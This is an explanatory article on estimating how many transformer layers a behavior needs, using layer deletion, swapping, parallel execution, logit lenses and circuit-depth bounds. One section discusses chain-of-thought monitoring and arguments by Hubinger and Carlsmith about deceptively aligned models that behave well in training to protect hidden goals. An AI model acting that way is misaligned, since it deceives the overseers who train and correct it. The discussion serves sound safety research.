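# Deleting and skipping layers to estimate how much depth a language model's behavior needs

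## What it means for a behavior to need depth

Layer deletion is a way to find out how much of a language model's computation a behavior relies on. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a stack of layers that text passes through in order. Researchers remove layers, bypass them for some inputs, or swap two neighboring layers, and then test what the model can still do. It can often still do a good deal with a sizeable share of its layers removed. The number of layers needed to name a capital city or add two numbers depends heavily on what "needed" means, and people use the word "depth" for several quantities that can differ a lot within one model.

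### The stack of layers

A model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through the layers in order. After the final layer, an output step turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities are used to choose the next token. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers.

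A layer here means one block of the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share. It has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds it on, so that a whole layer amounts to

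hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ)

where hₗ is the vector entering layer l and fₗ(hₗ) is everything the layer adds. (The notation leaves out the earlier positions, which attention also reads.) The running vector is the residual stream. Unrolled over the whole stack, the final vector equals the starting vector plus the sum of every layer's contribution. Deleting layer l removes its term from the sum, and hₗ moves on to the next layer as it was. The later terms usually change as well, because the later layers now compute from a different input.

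A standard transformer runs every token through the same number of layers, however hard the task is. The 48-layer GPT-2 runs all its layers to predict the word after "the United States of", and does the same for the last digit of a long multiplication. Attention takes more arithmetic when the text is long, but the number of layers doesn't change. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), a post on an AI safety forum, gives a practical reason for the fixed number: training improves a network by small continuous adjustments, and nobody had a good way to adjust the number of layers like that. Some newer designs do run a group of layers a variable number of times. In a standard transformer, though, the compute used on a token doesn't show how many layers the token needed.

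### Reading a prediction partway up

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, as a way to inspect a model's intermediate layers with little compute. Every layer of GPT-2 outputs a vector of the same size, so one can apply the model's output step to a vector from a middle layer and see which next token the model would have predicted there.

Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that vectors have two entries and the vocabulary has two tokens, "Paris" with output vector (1, 1) and "Rome" with output vector (1, −1). The prompt asks for the capital of France. Halfway up, the residual stream is (2, 0.2). Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives each token a raw score, its logit: 2.2 for Paris and 1.8 for Rome. The softmax function, which exponentiates the logits and rescales them to sum to one, turns these into probabilities of about 60% and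 40%. At the top of the stack the vector is (2, 1.1), the logits are 3.1 and 0.9, and the probabilities are 90% and 10%. (Real models also normalize the vector first.)

A natural follow-up is how far the halfway prediction is from the final one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

with the sum running over all tokens x. Taking the final prediction as P and the halfway one as Q gives 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Equal distributions would give zero. Swapping P and Q gives 0.31, so the order matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

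Using the logit lens on GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that intermediate predictions move toward the final one through the layers and often get close to it well before the last layer. But the remaining layers may still matter. In one passage from the same post, the model has to copy the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, and the right answer appears only in the very last layers. The information was already in the network, but in a form the lens could not show. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, because layers may represent the same feature in different ways. On a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. The paper's own method, the tuned lens, trains a small translator for each layer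 and got sensible predictions from the same layers. Both lenses only read the residual stream, so finding out whether a layer matters requires interfering with it.

### The ceiling, the depth used and the depth needed

The architecture limits how many steps a network can carry out in sequence between its input and the next token, where each step needs the result of the one before. This limit is the network's serial depth. Measured in layers, it equals the total number in the stack.

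The depth a trained model uses for a behavior is the number of layers that causally contribute to it when the whole network is running. The depth the behavior needs is the smallest number of layers that would be enough to produce it. These numbers differ whenever the network has redundant layers. Suppose layers 10 and 14 both supply the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and either would be enough. The intact model uses both layers but needs only one of them. Deleting either layer alone would leave the answer unchanged, so an experimenter who tested only single deletions might wrongly conclude that neither layer contributes.

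Depth needed can be defined exactly. Let K be a subset of the model's layers, and let s(K) be the model's score on some behavior when only the layers in K run, in their original order, with every other layer passing its input along unchanged. Then for a tolerance ε,

depth needed = the smallest |K| such that s(K) ≥ s(all layers) − ε

where |K| is the number of layers in K. If the rules allow repair, s(K) becomes the best score the cut-down model reaches after any permitted fix, for instance a short round of further training (fine-tuning). Leaving the model alone is always among the permitted fixes, so allowing repair can lower the number but never raise it.

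A hypothetical model with four layers shows how much depends on the choices. Each row of the table gives the best result for a given number of layers. A single layer gets nothing right, with or without repair.

| Layers kept | Repair | Capitals, % correct | Addition, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | 95 | 90 |
| 1, 2, 4 | none | 94 | 70 |
| 1, 4 | none | 88 | 10 |
| 1, 4 | short fine-tuning | 94 | 55 |

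With a tolerance of two percentage points and no repair, capitals need three layers and addition needs all four. Raising the tolerance to ten points reduces the number for capitals to two but leaves addition at four. Keeping the tolerance at two points but allowing the fine-tuning also reduces the number for capitals to two. The choice of score matters just as much. In the Paris example, the model's first-choice answer is the same halfway through the layers as at the end, so the two predictions are equally accurate, but a test that allowed a KL divergence of at most 0.1 would reject the halfway one. A claim such as "naming capitals needs two layers" is therefore incomplete without the score, the tolerance and the repair rule.

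Results need particular caution when the model is fine-tuned to repair it after layers are deleted. A little fine-tuning may only correct the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap. With enough fine-tuning, the remaining layers can learn the behavior afresh. The result is still useful, but it then shows what a shallower network can learn to do rather than how the original model produced the behavior.

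The number of layers a behavior needs can also differ from the number of serial steps. A behavior may need twelve layers because it takes twelve steps, each depending on the one before, or because the relevant facts are spread across twelve layers that could, in principle, have worked in parallel. The definition above gives twelve in both cases.

### The ceiling counted in operations

"Layer" is a loose unit. Is a normalization step a layer? Does attention count for more than a plain matrix multiplication? To get around this, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, borrowed a measure from complexity theory. They treat the network as a circuit of elementary operations, each of which either combines two numbers (adding them, say) or applies a simple function to one. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest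 path from input to output. The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (longest path in C)

The size of the circuits can grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without that limit, a shallow circuit could compute any function by using a gigantic lookup table. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between points in the computation that a human could interpret, normally the input and output tokens.

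Finding the shallowest circuit for a behavior is infeasible in general, but any circuit that produces the behavior gives an upper bound on the depth needed, and the network's own arithmetic is such a circuit. The bound is the number of operations along the longest path through the network, with operations that run in parallel counted as one step. Summing n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because pairs can be added simultaneously. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. The first hidden layer adds 2 steps (a multiplication and an activation function), the second adds 4 (a multiplication, two rounds of addition and an activation function), and the output adds 3 (a multiplication and two rounds of addition), for an upper bound of 9.

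They did the same by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, each at its maximum text length. The last column here shows their bound divided by the number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Operations per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

So the bound is roughly proportional to the number of layers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found the same across open models. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, their bound is roughly L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), with the logarithms rounded up. It grows only logarithmically with the width of the vectors and the length of the text. For Gemma 3 27B, this formula gives about 5,300, less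 than half the figure in the table, because the two groups allow different elementary operations and arrange them differently.

The bound can depend heavily on which points are treated as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) applies the measure to a model that drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it over up to 48 rounds. If the states passed between rounds are treated as opaque, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model. If they are treated as interpretable, it falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's bound.

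This calculation is useful for comparing architectures but nearly useless for studying any one behavior, most obviously because it needs only the architecture. A copy of Gemma 3 1B with random weights would produce gibberish, yet it gets the same 4,490 as the finished model. The figure is also the same for every prompt of the same length. Learning that a model named the capital of France in at most 4,490 consecutive operations therefore rules out almost nothing. Consecutive operations are also a poor unit for measuring depth. In most layers of Gemma 3 1B, the longest path has 169 operations, of which 68 belong to the four steps that only rescale the vector before and after attention and the MLP, while the MLP itself accounts for 28. Sheffield and colleagues found a related problem with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They attribute its high score to a flaw in their definition, because the score comes from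 long serial chains that involve very little computation.

### Why people want the number

Opaque serial depth grew out of concern about chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which developers can monitor for signs of trouble. During one pass through the model, information moves up the layers and to later positions, never back down. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. Reasoning too long to fit in a single pass must therefore appear in the text. One can test from the outside how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning by limiting the number of tokens it writes. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), models limited to 32 tokens scored 68% to 95% on MMLU and ARC, two collections of multiple-choice questions. But 32 tokens mean up to 32 passes, as the paper acknowledges, and the scores don't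 show whether an answer took six layers or all of them.

The other motive is concern about deception. A speed prior is a tendency of training to favor computations that finish quickly. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, considered a model that has goals of its own and behaves well in training only so that training will not change them. Besides doing the task, such a model must work out that behaving well serves its goals, which Hubinger counted as at least a couple of steps that an honest model skips. He doubted that a speed prior would help much. He said speed is usually "more of a hard cap than a soft bias", since the size of the model fixes how long it can run, and he argued that picking the fastest model that fits the data yields one that generalizes badly. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues instead that a moderate preference for speed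 reduces performance only slightly and may be enough to tip training toward honesty. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, made a rough estimate of the extra computation. He imagined a network with 1,000 layers and just under 10,000 serial steps, in which the deceptive reasoning takes ten steps, or about 0.1% of the computation. He thought this disadvantage probably outweighs the advantage a schemer gets from having a simpler goal, but also that both effects could easily be too small to matter given the noise in training.

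Carlsmith's percentage depends on how much of the network's depth one step of reasoning uses. If each step took a full layer, ten steps would fill 1% of his imagined network and 16% of the 62 layers in Gemma 3 27B. Even then, the steps would add no running time, because a standard transformer runs all its layers regardless. They would be a drawback only if they displaced work on the task, which depends on how many layers the task leaves free.

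## Deleting, skipping and swapping single layers

To test whether a task needs a particular layer, researchers can remove the layer and see whether the model can still do the task. They also reorder layers or change a layer's input to answer different questions. None of these experiments alters the model's weights.

### The interventions

Suppose two neighboring layers, A and B, normally run in that order. The vector h enters the pair, and A(h) and B(h) are what each layer adds when its input is h. Each intervention passes a different vector to the rest of the model.

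| Intervention | Vector leaving the pair |
|---|---|
| None | h + A(h) + B(h + A(h)) |
| Delete A | h + B(h) |
| Replace A by its average output Ā | h + Ā + B(h + Ā) |
| Swap A and B | h + B(h) + A(h + B(h)) |
| Run A and B in parallel | h + A(h) + B(h) |

Deletion, also known as zero ablation, leaves every other layer in place and in order. It removes both what A computed about this particular text and anything A adds to every text. Suppose one entry of A's output is always between 9.9 and 10.1. That entry carries almost no information about the text, but the later layers have always received a value near 10 there, so the model may fail after the deletion simply because that constant is missing.

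Mean ablation avoids this by replacing A's output with its average over a large sample of text, which keeps the constant and removes only the part that varies with the text. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* argues for using averages because setting values to zero can push a network into states it doesn't normally enter, which makes the damage hard to interpret. Its argument is about single directions in the residual stream rather than whole layers. The layer experiments below use plain deletion, so some of the damage they report may come from missing constants.

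Skipping a layer means deleting it only for chosen inputs or token positions. With the prompt "The capital of France is", deleting layer 10 changes the vectors at every word. Skipping it only at "is" leaves the vector at "France" unchanged, and later layers can still use that vector through attention. An experimenter can skip positions selectively to find out whether layer 10 matters for processing the country or for producing the answer.

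Swapping two layers keeps both and changes only the input each one receives. An experimenter can also run a longer span of layers in reverse or random order. In a parallel run, every layer in the span receives the vector that enters the span, so none of them can use another's output.

### What a swap can detect

Suppose a prompt asks a toy model for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The model's residual stream has three entries, for "Eiffel Tower", "France" and "Paris". The stream starts at (1, 0, 0), and the model answers "Paris" if the last entry ends above 0.8.

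In one version of this model, layer A adds the first entry to the second, and layer B adds the second entry to the third. In the normal order, the stream goes from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1), which gives the right answer. If B runs first, it adds nothing because the second entry, "France", is still zero. A then fills in "France", but no later layer uses it to produce "Paris".

In another version, A and B each add half of the first entry to the third. Both read only the input, so either order gives (1, 0, 1). The table shows the final "Paris" entry for both versions.

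| Intervention | B reads what A wrote | Both read the input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Delete A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Delete B | 0 | 0.5 |
| Swap A and B | 0 | 1 |
| Run A and B in parallel | 0 | 1 |

Deleting either layer ruins the answer in both versions, so deletion alone can't distinguish them. Swapping the layers can, because it harms the answer only in the version where one layer depends on the other.

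In a real model, harm from swapping layers A and B is weaker evidence that B depends on A, because the swap makes two changes at once. B no longer receives A's output, and A receives B's output, which it normally never does. If A handles this unfamiliar input badly, the swap hurts performance even if B doesn't depend on A. Running the two layers in parallel is a better test because A's input stays the same and only B's changes.

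A harmless swap of adjacent layers is also limited evidence, because it tests only whether the order of those two layers matters. If layer 20 depends on the output of layer 10, no single swap of neighbors will put layer 20 before layer 10. A model could carry out ten dependent steps, one in every third layer, and perform just as well after any such swap. Detecting a chain like that requires reordering layers, or running them in parallel, over a longer span.

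### Scoring the damage

Researchers often score an intervention against the intact model, either by the KL divergence between the two models' predictions or by how often their top tokens agree. One score can show a large change when the other shows little or none. In the earlier Paris and Rome example, the two predictions shared a top token but had a KL divergence of 0.23. If a deletion instead lowers "Paris" from 51% to 49% and raises "Rome" from 49% to 51%, the top token changes, but the KL divergence is below 0.001. Neither score depends on the right answer, so correcting one of the intact model's mistakes counts as damage.

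Other scores use the real text or the correct answers. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text: a perplexity of 6 means that the model is, on average, about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones. Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions the model gets right. It needs a correction for guessing, because a model that has lost everything still gets about 25% on questions with four options. The usual fix is to rescale the score:

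retained ability = (score − chance) / (intact score − chance)

A model whose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 45% to 35% has lost half of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

### One layer at a time

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) deleted each of the 32 layers of the language model Pythia 6.9B in turn and measured how well the model still predicted the Pile, a large public collection of text. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer produced a "nearly imperceptible" increase in perplexity.

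This result is an average over all kinds of text, so a layer could be indispensable for some behavior even if deleting it barely changes the average. Suppose a layer matters for only one token in a thousand, and deleting it makes the right token about 150 times less likely there. The loss on that token rises by about 5, since ln 150 is about 5. Averaged over a thousand tokens, the rise is 0.005, which increases perplexity by about half a percent.

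Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) made a much broader survey in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. The June 2025 version covers 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Microsoft's Phi, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. They deleted each layer in turn and, separately, swapped each layer with the next. They measured KL divergence and top-token agreement on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using one million tokens from the Pile, and ran three benchmarks on all 16 models.

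Each deletion had a matching swap. If the swap ran the layers in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, the deletion ran 1, 2, 4, 5. The two runs differ only in whether layer 3 runs late or not at all.

The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 predictions without any fine-tuning, but the damage depended heavily on which layer was changed. Deleting or swapping the first layer severely damaged predictions in every model, spreading them over many tokens rather than collapsing them onto one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little damage. This pattern led Lad and colleagues to propose that models work in four stages.

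In the middle layers, swaps did less harm than deletions. Given how the researchers matched the runs, this means that running a layer one place late is usually better than deleting it. They took the swap result as a sign that some of the model's operations commute, meaning their order makes no difference, but said this needed more experiments.

An appendix gives more direct evidence from Pythia 1.4B and the largest GPT-2. It compares what a layer adds in its normal place with what it adds after a swap, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was generally high, so moving a layer by one place doesn't much change what it adds. In the notation of the table of interventions above, this means B(h) is close to B(h + A(h)).

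One exception was attention in the second half of Pythia 1.4B, which became more sensitive to its position. Another was the MLPs before the midpoint, where a layer run one place early produced an output closer to the usual output of the layer it displaced than to its own. This suggests that neighboring layers there do overlapping work, and that what each contributes depends partly on what is still missing from the vector.

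So most single layers in these models are dispensable on average, and most neighboring layers can be swapped. Neither result shows how many layers a model could lose at once, or whether layers depend on each other in longer chains.

### Whole spans out of order

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, applied the interventions to spans of middle layers. They mainly used the 32-, 40- and 80-layer versions of Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and BERT-Large, an older 24-layer Google model that reads text in both directions. They kept the Llama weights frozen in the main experiments. BERT's standard evaluation includes fine-tuning, which may have helped that model adapt, so the Llama results better isolate the effects of the interventions.

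"Transformer Layers as Painters" takes its title from an analogy with painters on an assembly line, each of whom adds a few strokes to a canvas and passes it on. If all the painters understand the canvas in the same way, one can drop out or change places without ruining the picture.

Single-layer results for the smallest Llama 2 were much like those of Lad and colleagues: the model tolerated deletion and swapping of its middle layers, but not of its first and last few. The experiments on longer spans always altered a block centered on the middle of the stack and widened it step by step. The table ranks the treatments from least to most harmful, based on how well the 32-layer Llama 2 did across the benchmarks.

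| Treatment of the middle layers | What happens to their work |
|---|---|
| Parallel, three rounds | Each layer runs three times, reading the averaged result of the last round |
| Random order | Each layer runs once, in a shuffled order (average of ten shuffles) |
| Reverse order | Each layer runs once, last to first |
| Parallel, one round | Each layer runs once on the same input, and the results are averaged |
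| Deletion | The layers don't run |
| Copies of the center layer | One layer runs over and over in place of the others |

Every treatment that kept the original layers did better than deleting them, so even in reverse order the layers were still useful on inputs quite unlike those they had in training. Replacing them with copies of the center layer was by far the worst treatment, worse even than deleting them, so the middle layers are not interchangeable. This result also complicates using such interventions to measure depth, because an intervention can do damage through what it adds to the residual stream as well as through what it removes.

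Sun and colleagues suggest that the repeated rounds succeed because some layers contribute only after others have done their part, but the rounds may simply make up for the effect of averaging. A layer's output normally includes the vector it received, so averaging the outputs of ten layers keeps that vector whole but cuts each layer's own contribution to a tenth. The span would then need about ten rounds to add as much as usual. The best number of rounds did grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the span, which fits this explanation at least as well as theirs. The single parallel round may therefore have performed poorly as much because the layers' contributions shrank as because the layers no longer ran in order.

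How quickly scores fell depended on the task. They fell relatively slowly on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and WinoGrande, where it works out what an ambiguous word refers to. Under most treatments, they fell fastest on ARC, a set of science exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. In the single parallel round, GSM8K was the only benchmark where scores didn't fall gradually.

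One wrong answer came from a problem asking for the cost of three sets of clothes, with shorts at $16.50, pants at $22.50 and shoes at $42. With a few middle layers run in parallel, Llama 2 still set up the right multiplications but calculated $50.50, $70.50 and $142 instead of $49.50, $67.50 and $126. It then added its own figures incorrectly, getting $192.50, although they sum to $263. The correct total is $243.

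Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on the order of layers than tasks that rely mostly on meaning. The drop on GSM8K may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the model has to write out a whole solution and one bad token can spoil it. If an intervention corrupted 2% of tokens independently, only about 13% of 100-token solutions would have no corrupted tokens, while scores on a test that needs a single choice would barely change. But scores on ARC, which doesn't require long answers, also fell steeply, so answer length can't be the full explanation.

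It is less clear how far these results apply to other models. When Sun and colleagues deleted the same fraction of layers from each of the three sizes of Llama 2, performance declined in much the same way, and Mistral 7B behaved like the smallest Llama 2 model. Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially when its layers were reordered. Yet deleting any single layer after the first had hardly raised its perplexity, so a model that tolerates single deletions may not tolerate reordering.

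### More layers than steps

*CQIL* (2024) ran layers in parallel to make models faster. The method first gives a layer the input of an earlier layer and measures how much performance drops. If the drop is small, the layers can run at the same time. The inputs to different layers were more alike in larger models, which suggests that larger models have more layers that can run this way.

Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues took the idea further with the 32-layer Llama 2 in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025). They added the layers' contributions in full instead of averaging them, so their parallel runs are a better test of whether layers depend on each other than Sun and colleagues' runs. The intact model had a perplexity of 6.2 on their sample of text. Each row below is a separate experiment on a span of layers.

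| Treatment | Span | Steps in sequence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32 | 6.2 |
| Shuffle the layers | 15 to 25 | 32 | 9.1 |
| Run the whole span in parallel | 17 to 27 | 23 | 9.3 |
| Run neighboring pairs in parallel | 4 to 29 | 19 | 9.1 |

With pairs, layers 4 and 5 run in parallel, then layers 6 and 7, and so on. This mostly preserves the order of the layers, and it worked over a much longer span than running every layer in parallel. Groups of three did less well. Calvo González and colleagues call the loss from pairing "minor", but perplexity rose by almost half. Still, if every layer had strictly depended on the one before it, the model would presumably have broken down completely.

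To gain speed, they then modified the pairing so that the two attention parts of a pair run side by side, followed by the two MLPs, also side by side. Each MLP takes the combined result of both attention parts as input. They tested this version on benchmarks without retraining. MMLU is a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, and PiQA consists of questions about everyday physical situations. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

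| Steps in sequence | MMLU | ARC Challenge | HellaSwag | PiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (intact) | 45.8 | 52.0 | 78.2 | 80.1 |
| 27 | 46.3 | 50.9 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| 25 | 45.3 | 49.5 | 76.7 | 78.5 |
| 24 | 40.8 | 48.4 | 75.8 | 78.5 |
| 23 | 35.2 | 44.9 | 73.7 | 78.3 |

All 32 layers run in every row. The MMLU score hardly changes down to 25 steps, then drops sharply. At 23 steps, the model keeps about half of its above-chance score on MMLU but about 94% on PiQA. Both tests are multiple-choice, so answer length can't explain the gap. The smaller, 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B shows the same pattern. Its MMLU score hardly changes down to 23 steps, then falls from 54.8% to 46.9% at 22.

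These figures suggest that, if a loss of two percentage points is acceptable, PiQA needs at most 23 serial steps, MMLU and HellaSwag at most 25, and ARC Challenge at most 27. The true minimums could be lower, because Calvo González and colleagues tested only spans of pairs that ended at the same layer, and some other grouping might do as well with fewer steps. The sharp drop in MMLU at 24 steps may only mean that the pair added there, near layer 12, was a bad one to put in parallel.

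Deleting one layer and running two layers in parallel both shorten the sequence by one step. Deletion raised perplexity more, so the deleted layer was contributing something useful that didn't depend on its neighbor's output. The second version of the Eiffel Tower model is an extreme case because it needs both of its layers but only one step. So even if deletion experiments showed that a behavior needs 28 of a model's 32 layers, the behavior might need far fewer than 28 steps in sequence.

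## Why a network survives the loss of a layer

Deleting one middle layer usually reduces a language model's performance only slightly, but the intact model may still have used that layer. The conclusion we can draw from such a deletion depends on why it did so little harm. Researchers have offered four explanations, and all four can be true of the same network.

### Many short paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers made of residual blocks, which add their output to a running vector just as transformer layers do. Substituting each block's equation into the next gives, for three blocks,

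h₃ = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₀ + f₁(h₀)) + f₃(h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₀ + f₁(h₀)))

At every block, information can go through or around. A network of L blocks therefore has 2ᴸ paths from input to output. The number that pass through exactly k blocks is C(L, k), the number of ways to choose k blocks from L. Path lengths, counted in blocks, follow a binomial distribution, so most paths go through about half of the blocks. Deleting one block removes the half of all paths that run through it.

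A network can lose half of its paths with little change to its output. Suppose each of three layers multiplies its input by 0.1 and adds the result to the stream, so that an input of 1 comes out as 1.1³, or 1.331. Deleting one layer removes half of the paths but lowers the output by only about 9%, to 1.21.

| Layers on the path | Paths | Their contribution | Paths after one deletion | Their contribution |
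|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 1.331 | 4 | 1.21 |

The deletion lowers the output by only 9% because the paths it closes contribute little to it. Real layers are not linear, so a real network's output doesn't separate into one term per path, and a path is only a route that information can take.

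Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer network with 54 residual blocks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and then deleted blocks without retraining. Deleting any one block made no noticeable difference, apart from modest damage at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. In a 15-layer network of the older VGG design, which has no bypasses, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting more random blocks from the residual network raised its error smoothly, and so did swapping more random pairs. With ten of the 54 blocks gone, the error was around 20%, compared with about 6% for an intact network of that size and 90% for random guessing.

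Deleting blocks removes a larger share of long paths than of short ones. When a network of n blocks loses d of them, the share of paths of length x that stay open is C(n − d, x) / C(n, x). With ten of 54 blocks deleted, 34% of the paths through five blocks survive, but only 1.5% of those through 17 blocks and 0.04% of those through 27. Almost all of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights in training, came along short paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. Veit and colleagues then trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so no open path was ever longer than 23 blocks. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training.

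Other work from the same year gives mixed evidence on how shallow these networks are. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, found that paths shorter than half the network's depth dominate early in training, and that longer paths contribute more as training continues. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes a 14-layer network with ten parallel residual functions in each block and as many parameters as a 110-layer network. Its error was 6.42%, compared with 6.37% and 6.61% for two 110-layer networks. So this task needs few sequential steps if a new network can be trained for it.

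A behavior that survives the deletion of a layer can't depend on the single path that runs through every layer, because any deletion closes that path. But the path count depends only on the architecture, so it is little help in predicting how much a particular layer matters. Deleting the first layer closes exactly half of the paths, as does deleting a middle layer, yet Lad and colleagues found that losing the first layer severely damaged every model they tested.

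### Small corrections to a shared estimate

The path view also doesn't explain how a layer can keep working when its input has changed. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) raised this objection in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They suggested that neighboring blocks work on the same features instead of each building new ones, with the first block making a rough estimate and the others refining it. If an earlier block is missing, a later one would then still get its usual kind of input, only a little less refined.

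Let aₖ be the value of a feature after block k, and A its target value. Greff and colleagues treated each aₖ as an estimate of A and required it to be right on average, so that E[aₖ − A] = 0. Subtracting the conditions for consecutive blocks gives E[aₖ − aₖ₋₁] = 0, so what a block adds must average zero over the data. They tested this with 5,000 images on a 50-layer residual network, whose blocks form four groups. In three of the groups, the average error was close to zero and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. This test is lenient because, if the target is the value at the end of a group, less remains to be added after each block, and the spread tends to shrink even when the blocks add unrelated things.

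Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a reason why training would produce such corrections. If a block's addition f(h) is small, the loss ℒ after the block is approximately

ℒ(h + f(h)) ≈ ℒ(h) + f(h) · ∇ℒ(h)

The loss falls when the last term is negative, which happens when the block moves the vector against the gradient of the loss. Training therefore pushes every block in that direction. In four image classifiers, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the term was consistently negative, most strongly in the higher blocks. But in two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the vector by up to twice its length, and deleting them was catastrophic.

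When layers successively refine a feature, deleting one measures the effect of one more round of correction, not the layer's contribution in the intact network. Suppose a feature should reach 8 and each of four layers adds half of what is still missing, so that the value goes from 0 to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5. If any one layer is deleted, even the first, the other three bring the value to 7. The first layer supplied 4 of the 7.5 in the intact network, yet deleting it lowers the final value by only 0.5. Further deletions have larger effects. The second lowers the value by 1, the third by 2 and the fourth by 4.

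A small correction can also change the answer for a few inputs. Jastrzębski and colleagues looked at borderline images, where a change in probability of less than 10% would flip the answer to or from the correct class. Overall accuracy hardly changed over the last five blocks, but a sizeable share of the borderline images were classified correctly after the next block. Removing such a block would barely change average accuracy.

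*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that a language model's loss falls in inverse proportion to its depth, probably because layers with similar functions average out each other's errors. By that rule, the depth-dependent part of the loss would be only about 3% higher with 31 layers than with 32.

But neighboring layers can also partly cancel each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared layers' contributions over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma but not GPT-2 or Phi, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had written, mostly in the first two-thirds of the stack. The average cosine similarity between neighbors was about −0.2. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed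 the contribution, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing one, especially early in the stack. So the next layer would have reversed part of a deleted layer's contribution anyway, and may restore another part.

### Later components that make up the loss

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this kind of compensation in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. It measured a direct effect and a total effect for the attention part and the MLP of each layer. The direct effect is what the part itself adds to the logit of the model's top token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the part's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt and all later layers run on the changed input.

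For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct one, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers also lose something they may rely on. In one example, after the researchers replaced the attention output in layer 18, attention in layer 20 contributed much more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top token, also lowered it less after the replacement.

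In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes, and almost all of it came from the MLPs. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so the model had never been trained with parts missing.

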